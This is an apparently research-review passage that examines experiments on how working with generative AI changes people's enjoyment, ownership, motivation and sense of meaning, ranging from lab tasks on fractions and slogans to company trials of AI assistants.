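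Liu and colleagues corrected this in a second experiment with 585 people by testing everyone's skills before introducing the AI. Both gaps shrank. People who had lost the AI answered 71% of questions correctly, compared with 77% for the others, and skipped 10% compared with 7%, a difference that could easily be chance. Both gaps were clear again in a third experiment, in which 168 people answered reading comprehension questions. Those who had lost the AI answered 76% correctly and skipped 8%, compared with 89% and 1% for the others. People who lost the AI therefore performed worse in all three experiments and were clearly less persistent in two. The effects were smallest in the second experiment, the most carefully controlled test of fractions.

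In the second experiment, the people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers, 61% of the AI group, skipped the most problems. They skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 5% for people who had asked for hints. This resembles the difference between passive and active use in the study by Lee and colleagues, but here people chose how to use the AI, and their choices seem to reflect differences between them. People who had the AI and ignored it solved 89% of the final problems, against 77% for the group that never had it, although neither had received any help. The AI can't have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more able or more determined from the start, even though the short test beforehand had shown no significant difference.

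Liu and colleagues propose two causes, which roughly correspond to the two interpretations. One is that people who have seen an AI answer in seconds come to expect tasks to take seconds, so unaided work feels like more effort than it did before. The other is that people who use AI miss the experience of struggling with a problem, which they need in order to learn what they can do. The drop in correct answers also has a simpler explanation, which is that the people without AI had just practised on a dozen problems while the others had mostly watched.

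Liu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues did not test people again on another day, so their experiments don't show how long the losses last. The results so far favour the contrast explanation for enjoyment and satisfaction, but leave the question open for self-efficacy and meaning. An experimenter could separate the two interpretations by bringing people back a day later, or by giving a third group an easy first task without AI, such as submitting a text that a colleague has already written. If contrast is the cause, that group's enjoyment should also drop.

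Even a brief contrast effect could do harm, since someone who switches between a chatbot and unaided work six times a day could feel the drop each time. Liu and colleagues also think a shifted reference point could reinforce itself, because each time unaided work feels harder, people are more likely to hand over the next task. Wu and colleagues advise managers to schedule demanding solo work early in the day and AI-supported tasks later, which makes sense if contrast is the main problem. If the main problem is lower self-efficacy, the order of tasks would matter less than whether people use the AI actively.

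### Creative work and earned pay

The experiments described above used tasks that few people would do for pleasure, but *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) covers creative work, mostly writing, art and design. It reports lower intrinsic motivation with AI. In the first study, 201 American adults rated their motivation at an average of 4.93 out of 7 for a work they had made alone and 4.08 for one they had made with AI. In the second, the average ratings from 250 British adults were 4.81 and 4.21. Both differences are about half a standard deviation.

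However, participants in these studies recalled one work of each kind from their past instead of making something new, and the researchers randomized only which one they described first. Carson and colleagues chose this method because they doubted that people would feel much attachment to something they had made for an experiment. Their concern is reasonable and applies to every other experiment in this section. But with this method, participants rather than researchers had decided when to use AI.

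People may well have used AI for projects they already cared less about, and that choice could produce the whole difference in motivation. The researchers measured motivation by asking about people's reasons for making the work, such as "To grow and learn new things". Someone who wants to learn to draw has less reason to ask an AI for a drawing than someone who needs a flyer by Friday. In the second study, 59 people recalled a craft or hobby project for the work they made alone, but only 25 did for the work they made with AI.

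The motivation gap in the second study also disappeared once Carson and colleagues adjusted for how much effort people said the work had taken. They conclude that motivation responds to effort rather than to AI. But people use AI largely to save effort, so AI may lower motivation by reducing effort. The gap in authenticity, the feeling of having been oneself while creating, was wider (6.21 against 4.97) and remained after the adjustment. Participants also reported more guilt and shame about the work they made with AI, though the averages in the second study stayed below 2 out of 7, so few people can have been very troubled.

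In *Does AI-assisted labor change how earnings are spent?*, Zong and Lyu (2026) asked whether people feel they have earned money that an AI helped them make. They recruited 179 young adults through a university in Harbin, China, and had them produce three one-line advertising headlines for products such as earphones. They randomly assigned each person to one of three methods. Some wrote the headlines themselves, and others typed in three keywords, chose from three AI suggestions and could edit their choice. The rest clicked a button and confirmed whatever the AI wrote. Everyone earned 10 yuan, a little over a euro.

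| How people produced the headlines | Felt the pay was earned (1–7) | Ownership (1–7) | Effort (1–7) | Amount risked on a gamble, out of 10 yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote them alone | 6.05 | 6.01 | 5.62 | 5.39 |
| Chose and could edit AI suggestions | 4.83 | 4.99 | 5.18 | 5.72 |
| Clicked a button | 2.83 | 2.65 | 3.02 | 5.80 |

These effects on how people felt are very large. People who chose among AI suggestions reported almost as much effort as those who wrote alone, but their sense of ownership was one point lower. Ownership and effort were closely correlated across participants, so Zong and Lyu warn against treating them as separate causes.

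The researchers expected people who felt they hadn't earned the money to treat it as a windfall and take more risks with it. The last column shows how much participants put into a real gamble. The amounts rise slightly with more AI help, but chance could easily explain the differences. Participants' choice between a drinks voucher and phone credit showed no clear pattern either. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect on gambling of half a standard deviation or more, but not a small one. Ten yuan may also be too little for participants to think hard about.

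The button group's low ratings may not be a sign of harm. People who clicked a button had done almost nothing, and a rating of 2.65 for ownership accurately describes their part in the work. Low ownership is a harm only if they wanted to be the author. After each headline, Zong and Lyu also displayed a badge showing how the participant had produced it, which reminded participants of the AI's role just before they rated the headline. An employee who pastes a chatbot's text into an email gets no such reminder and may feel more like the author than these participants did.

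### Short tasks, paid participants and assigned use

All these experimenters except Carson and colleagues paid people for small tasks with no consequences outside the study. Online participants who finish early can leave with the same pay, while employees who finish early usually get more work. Some of the enjoyment Noy and Zhang measured may be relief at saving ten minutes, and workers would keep that benefit only if their employer let them keep the time.

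Online participants also never meet the person who receives their email, and nobody will praise or blame them for it. This probably makes passive use easier to enjoy. Our manager has to meet the person she has reviewed, so she might be much less comfortable with a text she hasn't thought about. But she knows her team and cares about her job, which could protect her sense of meaning in a way that a one-off task cannot.

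A poster from a psychology conference in May 2026 gives some support to this second possibility. In *Beyond Performance*, Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026) compared AI-assisted with manual work among 408 people. They found lower meaning and ownership with AI, but the effects were weaker among people who were highly satisfied with their jobs. If that holds up, AI would reduce meaning most for people who are least satisfied with their jobs. Scholars who expect technology to add meaning mainly to jobs that are already good would predict a similar pattern.

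Another difficulty is that researchers who tell participants to copy and paste take away their choice as well as their work. Part of the loss in Lee and colleagues' passive group could come from following a slightly silly instruction. People who use AI passively at work have often chosen to, perhaps because the task bores them, so they may lose less.

Without random assignment, it is hard to separate the effects of AI from differences between people who choose to use it and those who don't. The Star's *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (2026) reports a survey of 1,923 adults in the United States and Canada, in which people who relied on chatbots at work were less confident in their own reasoning. Relying on chatbots may have lowered their confidence, or people who already doubted themselves may have turned to chatbots.

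Noy and Zhang's method is a good compromise. They randomly chose who was offered ChatGPT and let each person decide whether and how to use it. This measures the effect of access to AI, which is what an employer controls when it buys a tool. But it doesn't show whether active or passive use caused the result. Researchers running trials inside companies have taken a similar approach over weeks and months.

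The button in Zong and Lyu's experiment comes closest to the AI agents of late 2026, because the person starts the work and approves it but does none of it. But a headline takes seconds to read, while an agent might work for hours on something its supervisor could not easily check, though she would be responsible for the result. Another difference is that in the experiments with a second task, people go back to doing similar work alone. Someone who supervises agents all day may seldom do that, so she would have few chances to feel the contrast or to find out whether she can still do the work herself.

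## Experiments on how the work is divided between person and AI

The experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that it matters which parts of the work employers leave to their staff. People who pasted in AI text lost some of their sense of ownership and meaning, while active users largely didn't. The active users drafted first and then refined the draft with AI, according to beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*. Other researchers have varied which stage of the work the AI handles, what role it plays and how much it does unasked.

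Our manager faces the same choices with her performance reviews. She could decide what each one should say and have a chatbot write it, or the chatbot could choose the content and she could reject whatever she dislikes. She could ask for suggestions when she wants them, or let the chatbot offer them unprompted.

### Who plans and who writes

In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026), 285 students wrote a 1,000-word story on each of two days, in 105-minute sessions. They all wrote alone on the first day. On the second day they all had ChatGPT 3.5 and some training in prompting it, and the researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of dividing the work with it.

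| | AI-led | Human-planned | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the paper | Human Confirmation | Human Creativity | Copilot |
| Idea and outline | AI | Student alone | Student and AI |
| Drafting and editing | AI | AI | Student and AI |
| Similarity among the group's stories (0.65 without AI) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Students in the AI-led group could prompt ChatGPT and accept or reject what it produced, but the researchers told them not to add their own ideas at any stage. Students in the human-planned group invented and outlined a story without AI, then had ChatGPT draft and edit it, and could only accept or reject the results. The copilot group worked with ChatGPT from the first idea to the last edit.

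On the second day, the AI-led group was less satisfied with the writing process than the other two groups, found it less flexible, and was less confident that it would produce the story they wanted. Their average flexibility rating fell from 5.10 out of 7 when they wrote alone to 4.31 when the AI led, a drop of 0.39 SD, and the other groups had no comparable drop. They credited ChatGPT with more of the story than the other groups did but rated its help lower.

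The satisfaction result is uncertain. Because some people tend to give higher ratings than others, Hosanagar and Ahn also compared how much each group's ratings had changed since the first day. The AI-led group again did worse, but chance could explain the difference. Only 248 students completed the second day's survey, about 83 per group, and chance alone typically produces a gap of about 0.15 standard deviations between groups of that size. The study could easily have missed a modest loss of satisfaction. It also had no group that wrote alone on both days, so its results can be used to rank the three designs but not to tell whether any of them is more satisfying than writing without AI.

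In 270 short essays about the experience, students in the AI-led group also expressed less pride in their stories and less sense of partnership with the AI. One felt "super removed from the content of the story". The researchers had a language model sort the essays by theme and a person check a fifth of them. The gap in partnership was still significant after correcting for the ten themes tested, but the gap in pride narrowly missed significance. Complaints about lost authorship or a lost personal voice differed less clearly between the groups. People who plan a story can still miss their own words, as did one student in the human-planned group who said the AI's text "just didn't have my voice".

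Students and outside raters also scored the stories from 1 to 7. The change in quality was 0.43 points (about 0.3 standard deviations) worse in the AI-led group than in the copilot group. The gap between the AI-led and human-planned groups was 0.27 points, which could be due to chance. Students who had written the best stories alone did worse when the AI led than when they had a part in the planning. The pattern was similar for students who scored high on a test of verbal creativity, which asks people to name words that are as unrelated as possible.

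This loss for stronger writers was in the quality of their stories. The study doesn't show that they minded being left out more than weaker writers did, though the theories of loss would predict it. In all three designs, weaker writers improved the most compared with their own earlier stories. Some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway, because a poor first story is partly due to bad luck.

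The study used a version of ChatGPT that was already old when the paper appeared in November 2026, and students in the AI-led group called its stories "generic" and "flat". Part of their dissatisfaction may have been with the stories rather than with their own small role. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the differences in satisfaction to last as models improve, because people want to exercise judgement whatever the AI can do. The difference in pride may last, but satisfaction with the result could change. The passive users in the study by Lee and colleagues were more satisfied with their first text than people who wrote alone, and a better model would probably increase that satisfaction while leaving the person even less to contribute.

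A brainstorming study by Guo and colleagues (2024) supports the idea that the planning stage is sensitive. According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary, AI weakened people's sense of ownership over the ideas by reducing their part in creating them, although people found it easier to come up with ideas when the AI seemed to think as they did. Our manager might also find it easier to come up with ideas but feel less ownership of them if a chatbot suggested what to write about a member of her team and she agreed.

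### Colleague, tool or boss

The AI's role in a job can vary even when the worker's share of the work stays the same. It can act as a teammate that contributes ideas, an adviser that responds when consulted, or a superior that assigns tasks and judges the results. Sadeghian and colleagues (2024) found that AI makes a job seem more meaningful when it acts as a teammate and less meaningful when it acts as a superior. Ghosh and colleagues, who include Sadeghian, report that the study also stressed a balance between workers' autonomy and their accountability.

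These findings come from participants who imagined a job and rated how it would feel, a method Sadeghian and Hassenzahl had already used in 2022. The method lets researchers change one feature of a job and hold the rest constant, which is very difficult in a real company. But it measures what people expect to feel. Someone who imagines taking orders from an AI may expect to hate it, then stop noticing after a week. She may also fail to foresee gradual effects, such as losing confidence after months of approving an AI's drafts.

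In a 2023 experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, also described by Ghosh and colleagues, people did real tasks in which an AI delegated part of the work to them. The delegation raised their self-efficacy, which in turn raised their satisfaction with the task, whether or not they knew the AI was delegating. This seems to conflict with Holm and Lorenz's earlier finding that AI reduces autonomy when it gives orders. Both findings may hold, because people can have less say over what they do next and still feel capable if they are given cases they handle well.

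Researchers know less about how an AI colleague compares with a human one. Corgnet, Fumagalli and Rezaei (2025) registered an online trial, *Human-AI interaction in the workplace*, to compare the two. Each participant will design a book cover from a summary of the book, either with another participant or with ChatGPT. The researchers plan to recruit 900 people, 600 in human pairs and 300 working with ChatGPT. The registry entry lists the trial as "in development", with a planned end date of January 2029, and gives no results.

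Corgnet and colleagues expect people to feel less connected to an AI partner but to find the partnership more focused on the task. They predict that both connection and focus make a task more enjoyable, so the loss of connection would reduce enjoyment while the gain in focus would increase it. If the trial found no difference in enjoyment, it could still show whether these two effects were cancelling each other out.

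The trial will also observe behaviour by having participants choose at the end between another creative task and a repetitive one. The researchers vary how long the repetitive task takes. As an invented example, suppose designing another cover takes ten minutes. Someone who prefers it to a two-minute chore must like designing covers more than someone who prefers it only to a ten-minute chore. The researchers calculate that they could detect a difference of about 0.87 points on a scale from 0 to 10, or roughly 0.24 SD. The trial should therefore detect effects that are small by the rule of thumb, though not the smallest ones.

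The trial compares an AI partner with a human partner, so even a clear result wouldn't show whether working with an AI is better or worse than working alone. This matters because many people use chatbots at work for tasks they used to do alone, such as drafting an email.

### An AI that speaks without being asked

Ghosh and colleagues studied AI in meetings by varying how skilled the AI was and how much initiative it took. Their 50 participants watched four short videos of a team discussing holiday plans and project updates, in which a loudspeaker on the table represented an AI called TAI. TAI gave precise, useful answers in two of the videos and vague or partly wrong ones in the other two. In one video of each pair it spoke only when someone addressed it by name, and in the other it repeatedly interrupted.

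Half the participants supervised other people in their own jobs and answered as if they were the team leader. The other half reported to a supervisor and answered as members of the team. Both groups rated the leader's job on an adapted version of the job characteristics questionnaire. The table gives the combined scores, out of 125.

| TAI in the video | Answering as the leader | Answering as a team member |
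|---|---|---|
| Unskilled, speaks when addressed | 46 | 48 |
| Unskilled, breaks in | 44 | 41 |
| Skilled, speaks when addressed | 50 | 41 |
| Skilled, breaks in | 22 | 18 |

Skill or initiative alone did little harm, but the combined score fell sharply when TAI had both. Between the two videos with a skilled TAI, ratings of the leader's autonomy and feedback were each about a third lower in the one where it interrupted, and the average of the three meaning dimensions was about a fifth lower. The combined score multiplies these three numbers, so it fell by more than half. Participants' direct ratings of how meaningful and satisfying the job was followed the same pattern.

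The participants who answered as the leader also rated, from 1 to 7, how much TAI seemed like a superior. A skilled TAI scored 2.28 when it waited to be called by name and 5.20 when it interrupted. Its score as a teammate fell from 5.44 to 2.96. Nobody had told participants that TAI was in charge. If Sadeghian and colleagues are right that an AI superior makes a job less meaningful, a company could accidentally create such a superior by turning on a feature that offers constant suggestions.

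Participants who answered as the leader felt more positive about the situation when TAI was skilled, while those who answered as team members felt less positive. One team member thought the leader had few ideas of his own and "therefore needs to consult TAI". A manager might be pleased with a good AI adviser without realising that her team respected her less because of it. The experiment in which students did more work when someone looked over their pages suggests that such recognition matters for motivation.

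With only 25 people in each group, most of the smaller gaps in the table could be chance, including the one between 41 and 50. The drop with a skilled TAI that breaks in is too large to be chance, but the videos are a weak guide to real work. Everyone watched all four, so participants could compare them and perhaps guess what the researchers were looking for. They also found it hard to imagine themselves in some of the scenes. The paper says that the ratings of how well they could do this were all above 4, the midpoint of the seven-point scale, but the average for the unskilled TAI that broke in was 3.84.

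A bigger problem is that TAI took initiative by interrupting. Participants called it "bossy" and "annoying", and a human colleague who talked over everyone might have scored as badly. Earlier studies of robots, which Ghosh and colleagues review, had mixed results on initiative. Whittaker and colleagues (2021) found that people preferred robots with more initiative because those robots seemed energetic. Peng and colleagues (2019) found that a robot that acted on strong assumptions intruded on people's decisions. People preferred a robot that guessed what they needed and let them confirm the guess.

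AI agents are designed to take the initiative, but they mostly do so out of sight. An agent that writes eight performance reviews overnight interrupts nobody, and the manager may not find it bossy. Yet it has made more of her decisions than TAI made for the team leader. The video study can't show whether people mind losing those decisions when the AI doesn't seem bossy.

### Mental effort or control

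AI might make tasks feel less meaningful only because people think less when they use it. If so, it would not matter much which stage of the work they did themselves or what role the AI played, as long as the task still took mental effort. Carson and colleagues' second study gives this idea some support, since how much effort people remembered making accounted for the gap in motivation between creative work done alone and with AI. Lee and colleagues' experiment also fits, because the people who pasted in AI text reported the least meaning and presumably thought least.

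Other results fit less well. In the story experiment, the three groups spent about the same total time on the second day, but the AI-led group was less proud of the result. Time is only a rough measure of mental effort. Still, students in that group struggled to steer the AI's stories, which often went somewhere they hadn't intended, so they made an effort but had little control. Hosanagar and Ahn relate the students' dissatisfaction to the IKEA effect, people's tendency to value things more when they have helped make them. They suspect that people need to make a meaningful contribution, and that effort alone is not enough.

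In Zong and Lyu's headline experiment, people who chose from AI suggestions felt clearly less ownership than people who wrote alone, though they reported nearly as much effort. Effort and meaning can also change by different amounts. When Nikolova and colleagues changed only who had supposedly written some slogans, task meaning fell very slightly, but the effects on effort were "sizeable" (Brookings, *When people think AI did the creative work*).

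So effort probably explains part of the loss but not all of it. The evidence for effort is also limited because none of these researchers assigned effort separately from AI help, and people usually report their effort after the task. Someone who found a task meaningful may remember trying harder, in which case reported effort would predict meaning without causing it.

A better test would give two groups the same AI draft and require the same effort from both. One group could change the argument, and the other could only check facts and correct the language. In our manager's case, the first group could decide that a review is unfair, while the second could only correct details such as its spelling. If only effort matters, both groups should find the task equally meaningful. If control also matters, the group that could change the argument should find it more meaningful.

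### What it costs to keep people involved

In the story experiment, leaving people a real part in the work did not seem to take extra time. Students reported taking 36.2% less time on the second day than on the first, and the reduction did not differ significantly between the three groups. Some of it may come from practice, because everyone wrote without AI first. The comparison between groups is more reliable because all three had the same practice.

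Drafting took 68.6% less time on the second day, while editing took longer in every group. The human-planned group spent more time on outlines but saved more time drafting. The copilot group saved less time drafting but then needed less editing. The AI-led group skipped planning, but planning was a small part of the total time, and students still had to get an acceptable story out of ChatGPT.

Suppose a review takes our manager 60 minutes, with 15 for deciding what to write, 35 for drafting and 10 for editing (invented numbers). If she does the deciding and the chatbot cuts drafting time by the same 68.6%, drafting takes 11 minutes. Editing took longer in the experiment, so we allow 14 minutes for it, which brings the total to 40. If she drafts the review herself, as the active users did in the study by Lee and colleagues, and the chatbot only halves the editing time, the total is 55. Both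 ways keep her involved, but she saves 20 minutes when the chatbot helps with drafting and 5 when it helps only with editing.

The designs also affect slow and fast workers differently. In the copilot group, a student who had taken 10 minutes longer than another on the first day took about 7 minutes longer on the second. The same 10-minute gap shrank to about 3 minutes in the AI-led group and disappeared in the human-planned group. An employer who wants predictable deadlines might prefer human planning, although fast workers would gain less from it. The human-planned stories were also the most varied of those written with AI, which matters to a company that sells ideas.

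These experiments lasted one session, and a division of labour that works for that long could become tiring over a year. People who keep only the planning and hard judgements lose the easier tasks in between. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Waardenburg of an organization that automated simple customer service tasks. Staff found more meaning in the emotional support they gave customers, but they missed the simple tasks that had given them a rest, and the remaining work felt heavy.

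An AI that waits for people to ask can also slow them down. In a 2023 study by Xu and colleagues, also covered in the review by Ghosh and colleagues, people edited videos to anonymize the subjects. They worked faster and missed less when the AI flagged uncertain cases too than when it flagged only high-confidence ones. A manager who asks for comments only when she is stuck won't hear about a mistake she hasn't noticed. She could write down her own judgement first and then let the AI raise every objection, which would keep the decision with her and take a few minutes per review.

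The finding that staying involved takes no extra time probably won't hold for AI agents. ChatGPT 3.5 needed so much steering that students who left everything to it saved no more time than the others. An agent that can write all eight reviews unaided would leave the manager only to read and approve them. If she still spent 15 minutes deciding what each person deserves to hear, that would add two hours, and her employer would have to think the time worth paying for.

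## Experiments on knowing that AI did the work

A manager who has a chatbot draft a review does less of the work herself and knows that a machine did the rest. Most of the experiments described so far changed both things at once, so they can't show whether the knowledge alone makes her part feel less worthwhile. Other researchers give everyone the same text and the same task, and vary only whom they name as the author. The manager, for example, would get a finished review to check and hear either that a colleague in human resources wrote it or that an AI did.

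### The slogan experiment

Nikolova and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in early 2025, with 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. Both samples came from nationally representative panels, so only about half of the participants had a job. The researchers thought people might find judging a machine's work more meaningful because they felt it needed a human judge, or less meaningful because they felt the machine had already done the part that mattered.

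The experiment had five steps:

1. Participants read that many people drink too little water. They rated, from 1 to 7, how meaningful they found the task of evaluating slogans for a campaign about it.
2. They read three slogans, such as "Don't wait, hydrate!" The researchers told a randomly chosen half that a marketing professional had written them, and the other half that AI-powered marketing software had.
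3. They rated each slogan's creativity and persuasiveness from 1 to 5.
4. They rated the meaning of the task again, and said how much they trusted the professional or the software to write a good slogan. (Half of the Dutch participants answered the trust questions first, which made little difference.)
5. They could add a slogan of their own if they had one.

Within each country, both groups saw identical slogans. The last step measured effort because participants could choose whether to write anything. All three researchers read the answers and counted those that at least two of them judged to be genuine slogans.

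The table shows how much lower the results were in the group that believed AI had written the slogans.

| Outcome | United States | Netherlands | Both countries | Both countries, in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in task meaning (1–7) | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Share who wrote a slogan | −0.5 points | −4.4 points | −3.4 points | −0.08 |
| Trust in the author's creativity (1–5) | −0.48 | −0.31 | −0.38 | −0.37 |
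| Rating of the slogans' creativity (1–5) | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.11 |

Task meaning fell by 0.07 SD, a small effect. The drop is statistically significant only when the two countries are combined, and even then the data are consistent with anything from almost no drop to one of about 0.13 SD. Nikolova and colleagues also compared the final ratings directly, adjusting for the first ones, and found a drop of 0.05 SD, which narrowly misses the usual standard for significance.

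Meaning also fell among people who thought a professional had written the slogans, by 0.13 points in the United States and 0.47 in the Netherlands. For Dutch participants, reading and rating three slogans about water reduced the task's meaning far more than learning that AI had written them.

About 26% of all participants wrote a slogan. The AI label lowered that share by 3.4 percentage points, or about 13%. The researchers' summary for Brookings calls this a 13% "increase", evidently by mistake. Nearly all of the drop came from the Dutch sample, but the American estimate is too imprecise to rule out an equally large drop, and the difference between the countries could be chance.

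### Why effort seemed to fall more than meaning

The 13% fall in effort is almost the same size as the 0.07 SD fall in meaning when both are measured in SDs. The effort measure is a yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 26%, so its SD is about 0.44, and the drop of 3.4 percentage points is about 0.08 SD.

Small changes in feeling can still visibly affect what people do, because people act only when their willingness passes a threshold. Suppose that willingness to write a slogan follows a bell curve and the most willing 27% of people write one. If an AI label lowers everyone's willingness by 0.07 SD, only 24.7% remain above the threshold. The campaign loses about 8% of its volunteered slogans, although hardly anyone would notice feeling any different. A loss of 13% would take a shift of about 0.1 SD. A company that depends on its staff to volunteer ideas would notice the drop in ideas long before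 a survey about meaning detected a change.

The two questions also concerned different activities, since participants rated the meaning of judging slogans but were invited to write one. Someone could find judging the slogans just as worthwhile and still see little point in writing a fourth when software can produce an endless number.

The results don't show that people wrote fewer slogans because the task meant less to them. If that were the reason, effort should have fallen most where meaning did, but the American sample had a slightly larger drop in meaning and almost no drop in effort. Among Dutch participants, the AI label lowered meaning by 0.22 points for those who scored low on conscientiousness and had no clear effect on those who scored higher. Its effect on slogan writing did not vary with conscientiousness in the same way. The difference in meaning is doubtful, because the researchers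 tested five personality traits for two outcomes in two countries, and about one of those 20 tests would be significant by chance alone.

Before collecting data, Milanova, Nikolova and Wang (2025) registered a plan, *Machines and Meaning*, with task meaning as the main outcome and slogan writing as a secondary one. They also planned to test whether trust in the author explained the effects. In the published paper, they used trust only to check that participants had noticed the label, so the cause of the drop in effort is still unclear.

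### A short story with an AI label

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, reported what looks like the opposite result for effort. They recruited 654 Americans online, introduced them to the author Jason Brown, and had them read the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in his style. The researchers told half of the participants that GPT-4 had written it, while the other half believed Brown had.

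Abel and Johnson stopped readers partway through the story and asked what they would give to read the ending. Participants could offer part of a 50-cent bonus and up to six minutes of copying out text. A random draw set the price, so people had no reason to offer less than the ending was worth to them. Readers who knew that AI had written the story rated it 0.28 SD lower, yet both groups offered about 18 cents and about 2.3 minutes of work. Even the 37% who said they would pay more for human writing offered about the same whether the story was labeled as human or AI writing.

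The 542 people who had offered to do enough work read the ending and then copied text for one minute. They all had the same time but chose their own pace, so Abel and Johnson took the number of words copied as a sign of motivation. The AI group copied 22.5 words on average, 17% more than the other group's 19.2 (the paper's text gives 19%).

This is weak evidence that an AI label makes people try harder. When Abel and Johnson capped the most extreme scores, the gap shrank to 1.7 words, which could easily be due to chance. People in the AI group were also less likely to remember a detail of the story (80% against 86%), which suggests they read it less carefully.

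Copying text also measures something different from volunteering a slogan. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, participants copied text in return for a story ending they had already read. The task took one minute however hard they worked and had nothing to do with writing fiction, so an AI author didn't make their typing any less necessary. Volunteering a slogan took extra time, brought no reward and was the same kind of work that the software had supposedly just done, so an AI label could easily make it seem superfluous. Abel and Johnson's participants were also the story's customers, whereas the slogan judges were helping to make a campaign.

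### Comparing oneself with a machine

*Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* (Reich and Teeny, 2025) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the slogan experiment. In the study, 400 online participants read a very short story about rain, written to a simple outline, and were told that either another survey participant or a generative AI had written it. When asked whether they would like to write a story with the same outline, 23.5% of those who thought AI had written the first one said yes, compared with 14.5% of those who thought a human had.

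Reich and Teeny explain this by social comparison, people's habit of judging their own ability against someone else's. Their participants thought AI was a worse storyteller than a fellow participant, so they felt better about themselves. They rated their confidence that they could have written a better story at an average of 5.00 out of 7 after the "AI" story and 3.90 after the "human" one. The researchers found the same pattern with jokes, a drawing, a poem and cartoon captions.

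In another experiment, participants who had seen a caption presented as AI-written rated their own captions as funnier than the other group rated theirs (3.52 against 3.16 out of 7), but three raters who didn't know which group had written each caption found no difference.

The table compares what the AI label did to behaviour in the three studies.

| Study | Participants could | Effect of the AI label |
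|---|---|---|
| Nikolova and colleagues | Write a slogan for a campaign | 3.4 points fewer did |
| Abel and Johnson | Offer work in return for a story's ending | No clear difference |
| Abel and Johnson | Copy text for one minute (only those who had offered enough work) | 17% more words, sensitive to extreme scores |
| Reich and Teeny | Say they would write a story of their own | 9 points more did |

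Chance is unlikely to explain why the results of the slogan and rain story experiments conflict. Reich and Teeny's data are consistent with an increase of about 1 to 17 points, and the slogan data with a decrease of about 1 to 6. Participants in the slogan experiment trusted the software less than the professional, so by Reich and Teeny's reasoning they should have felt encouraged too.

The results may differ partly because Reich and Teeny recorded only whether people agreed to write, and those who agreed could leave without writing anything. The slogan writers had to produce a slogan to be counted. The purpose of the writing may matter more. People write a story about rain for their own sake, and a poor machine story gives them reason to think they could do better. A campaign needs only a few good slogans, so once software is producing them, another from a member of the public may seem unnecessary.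 This second explanation fits Gans's model, in which people value being needed, but none of these researchers tested it.

The manager could have both reactions. After reading a clumsy AI draft, she might feel like a better writer but still not bother to suggest a new paragraph, because the company clearly intends to let the software write the reviews.

### How capable the machine seemed

Theories of loss are mostly about machines good enough to replace the worker, but participants in the slogan experiment had little reason to think the software was that good. The researchers told them that software had written the slogans, but not that it wrote them well. Participants trusted it less than a professional and rated its slogans slightly lower. The experiment therefore suggests that a machine's involvement slightly lowers the value of a person's part, but it does not test whether a capable machine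 has that effect.

Reich and Teeny's other experiments suggest that people's confidence depends on how able they think the author is, more than on whether the author is an AI. When participants read a factual paragraph about rain instead of a story, they thought AI and humans equally good at writing it, and the AI label no longer raised their confidence (3.05 against 3.03). In two further studies, participants became less confident in their own creative ability when the researchers described the author as having more emotional depth or more authenticity, and the drop was similar for AI and human authors.

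In Ghosh and colleagues' meeting videos, the AI's skill did little harm unless the AI also interrupted. This is some evidence against the idea that AI's ability alone devalues human work, but the AI was not doing anything the participants did for a living. A repeat of the slogan experiment could test the idea more directly by telling some participants that the software's slogans had beaten professionals' slogans in a blind comparison.

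The slogan experiment also leaves out most of what happens to workers who use AI. Participants in both groups judged slogans they had not written and never used the software, so nobody lost a task, a skill or a claim to authorship. Nikolova and colleagues contrast their result with three studies by Zhang and Amos (2026), who asked Americans to imagine creative jobs. Participants found the work less meaningful when the worker prompted an AI or corrected its output than when the worker did everything. They also expected less autonomy and less use of their skills, and the drop was greatest among people who work mainly for the interest of it. Those effects look larger than that of the label, although the scales are hard to compare and imagined jobs can exaggerate effects. If the comparison holds, losing part of the work matters more than knowing that AI did it.

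Supervisors of AI agents may nonetheless see themselves in the slogan judges, because they also assess work that a machine has finished. They do it for hours rather than minutes, are responsible for the result, and have often seen the agent do well what they used to do themselves. Nikolova and colleagues warn that even small effects could add up for people who see AI output often. People could also get used to it. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, about a related study of creative writing, leaves open whether readers' bias against AI labels will last, fade or reverse as such texts become common. Nikolova and colleagues questioned each participant only once, in the spring of 2025, so their experiment cannot show whether the effects would add up or fade for people who judge machine work every day.

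## Randomized trials in companies and clinics

Employees in a company trial use a tool for longer than participants in an online experiment do. They get used to it, their colleagues notice how they use it, and their employer decides what happens to the time it saves. Researchers can therefore measure outcomes that a twenty-minute task could not change, such as burnout, evening work and resignations. They can also wait for the tool's novelty to wear off.

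For example, our manager's company could give a chatbot to a randomly chosen half of its managers in January and compare the two halves in July. By then she might rely on the chatbot, have forgotten about it, or have four more people to review because each review takes less time.

Companies mostly agree to such trials because they want to know whether a tool is worth buying, and their software already records how much people produce. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, with 4,867 software developers in all. Their main finding was that developers with an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks. Researchers running trials like these usually treat workers' feelings as a secondary question, and some infer them from behaviour without asking anyone.

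### Customer support

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support staff at a software company, most of them in the Philippines, while the company introduced an assistant built on GPT-3. The main rollout took place in late 2020 and early 2021. The staff used chat to help customers who couldn't log in or pay their employees, and some customers swore at them. The assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents, and staff could send, edit or ignore its suggestions.

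In the main rollout, managers chose who would get the assistant and when, as training places became available, so this study was not a randomized trial. The researchers compared each person's results before and after getting the assistant, and used colleagues who did not have it as a benchmark. The company did randomize a pilot with about 50 people, but the researchers had no information on its control group.

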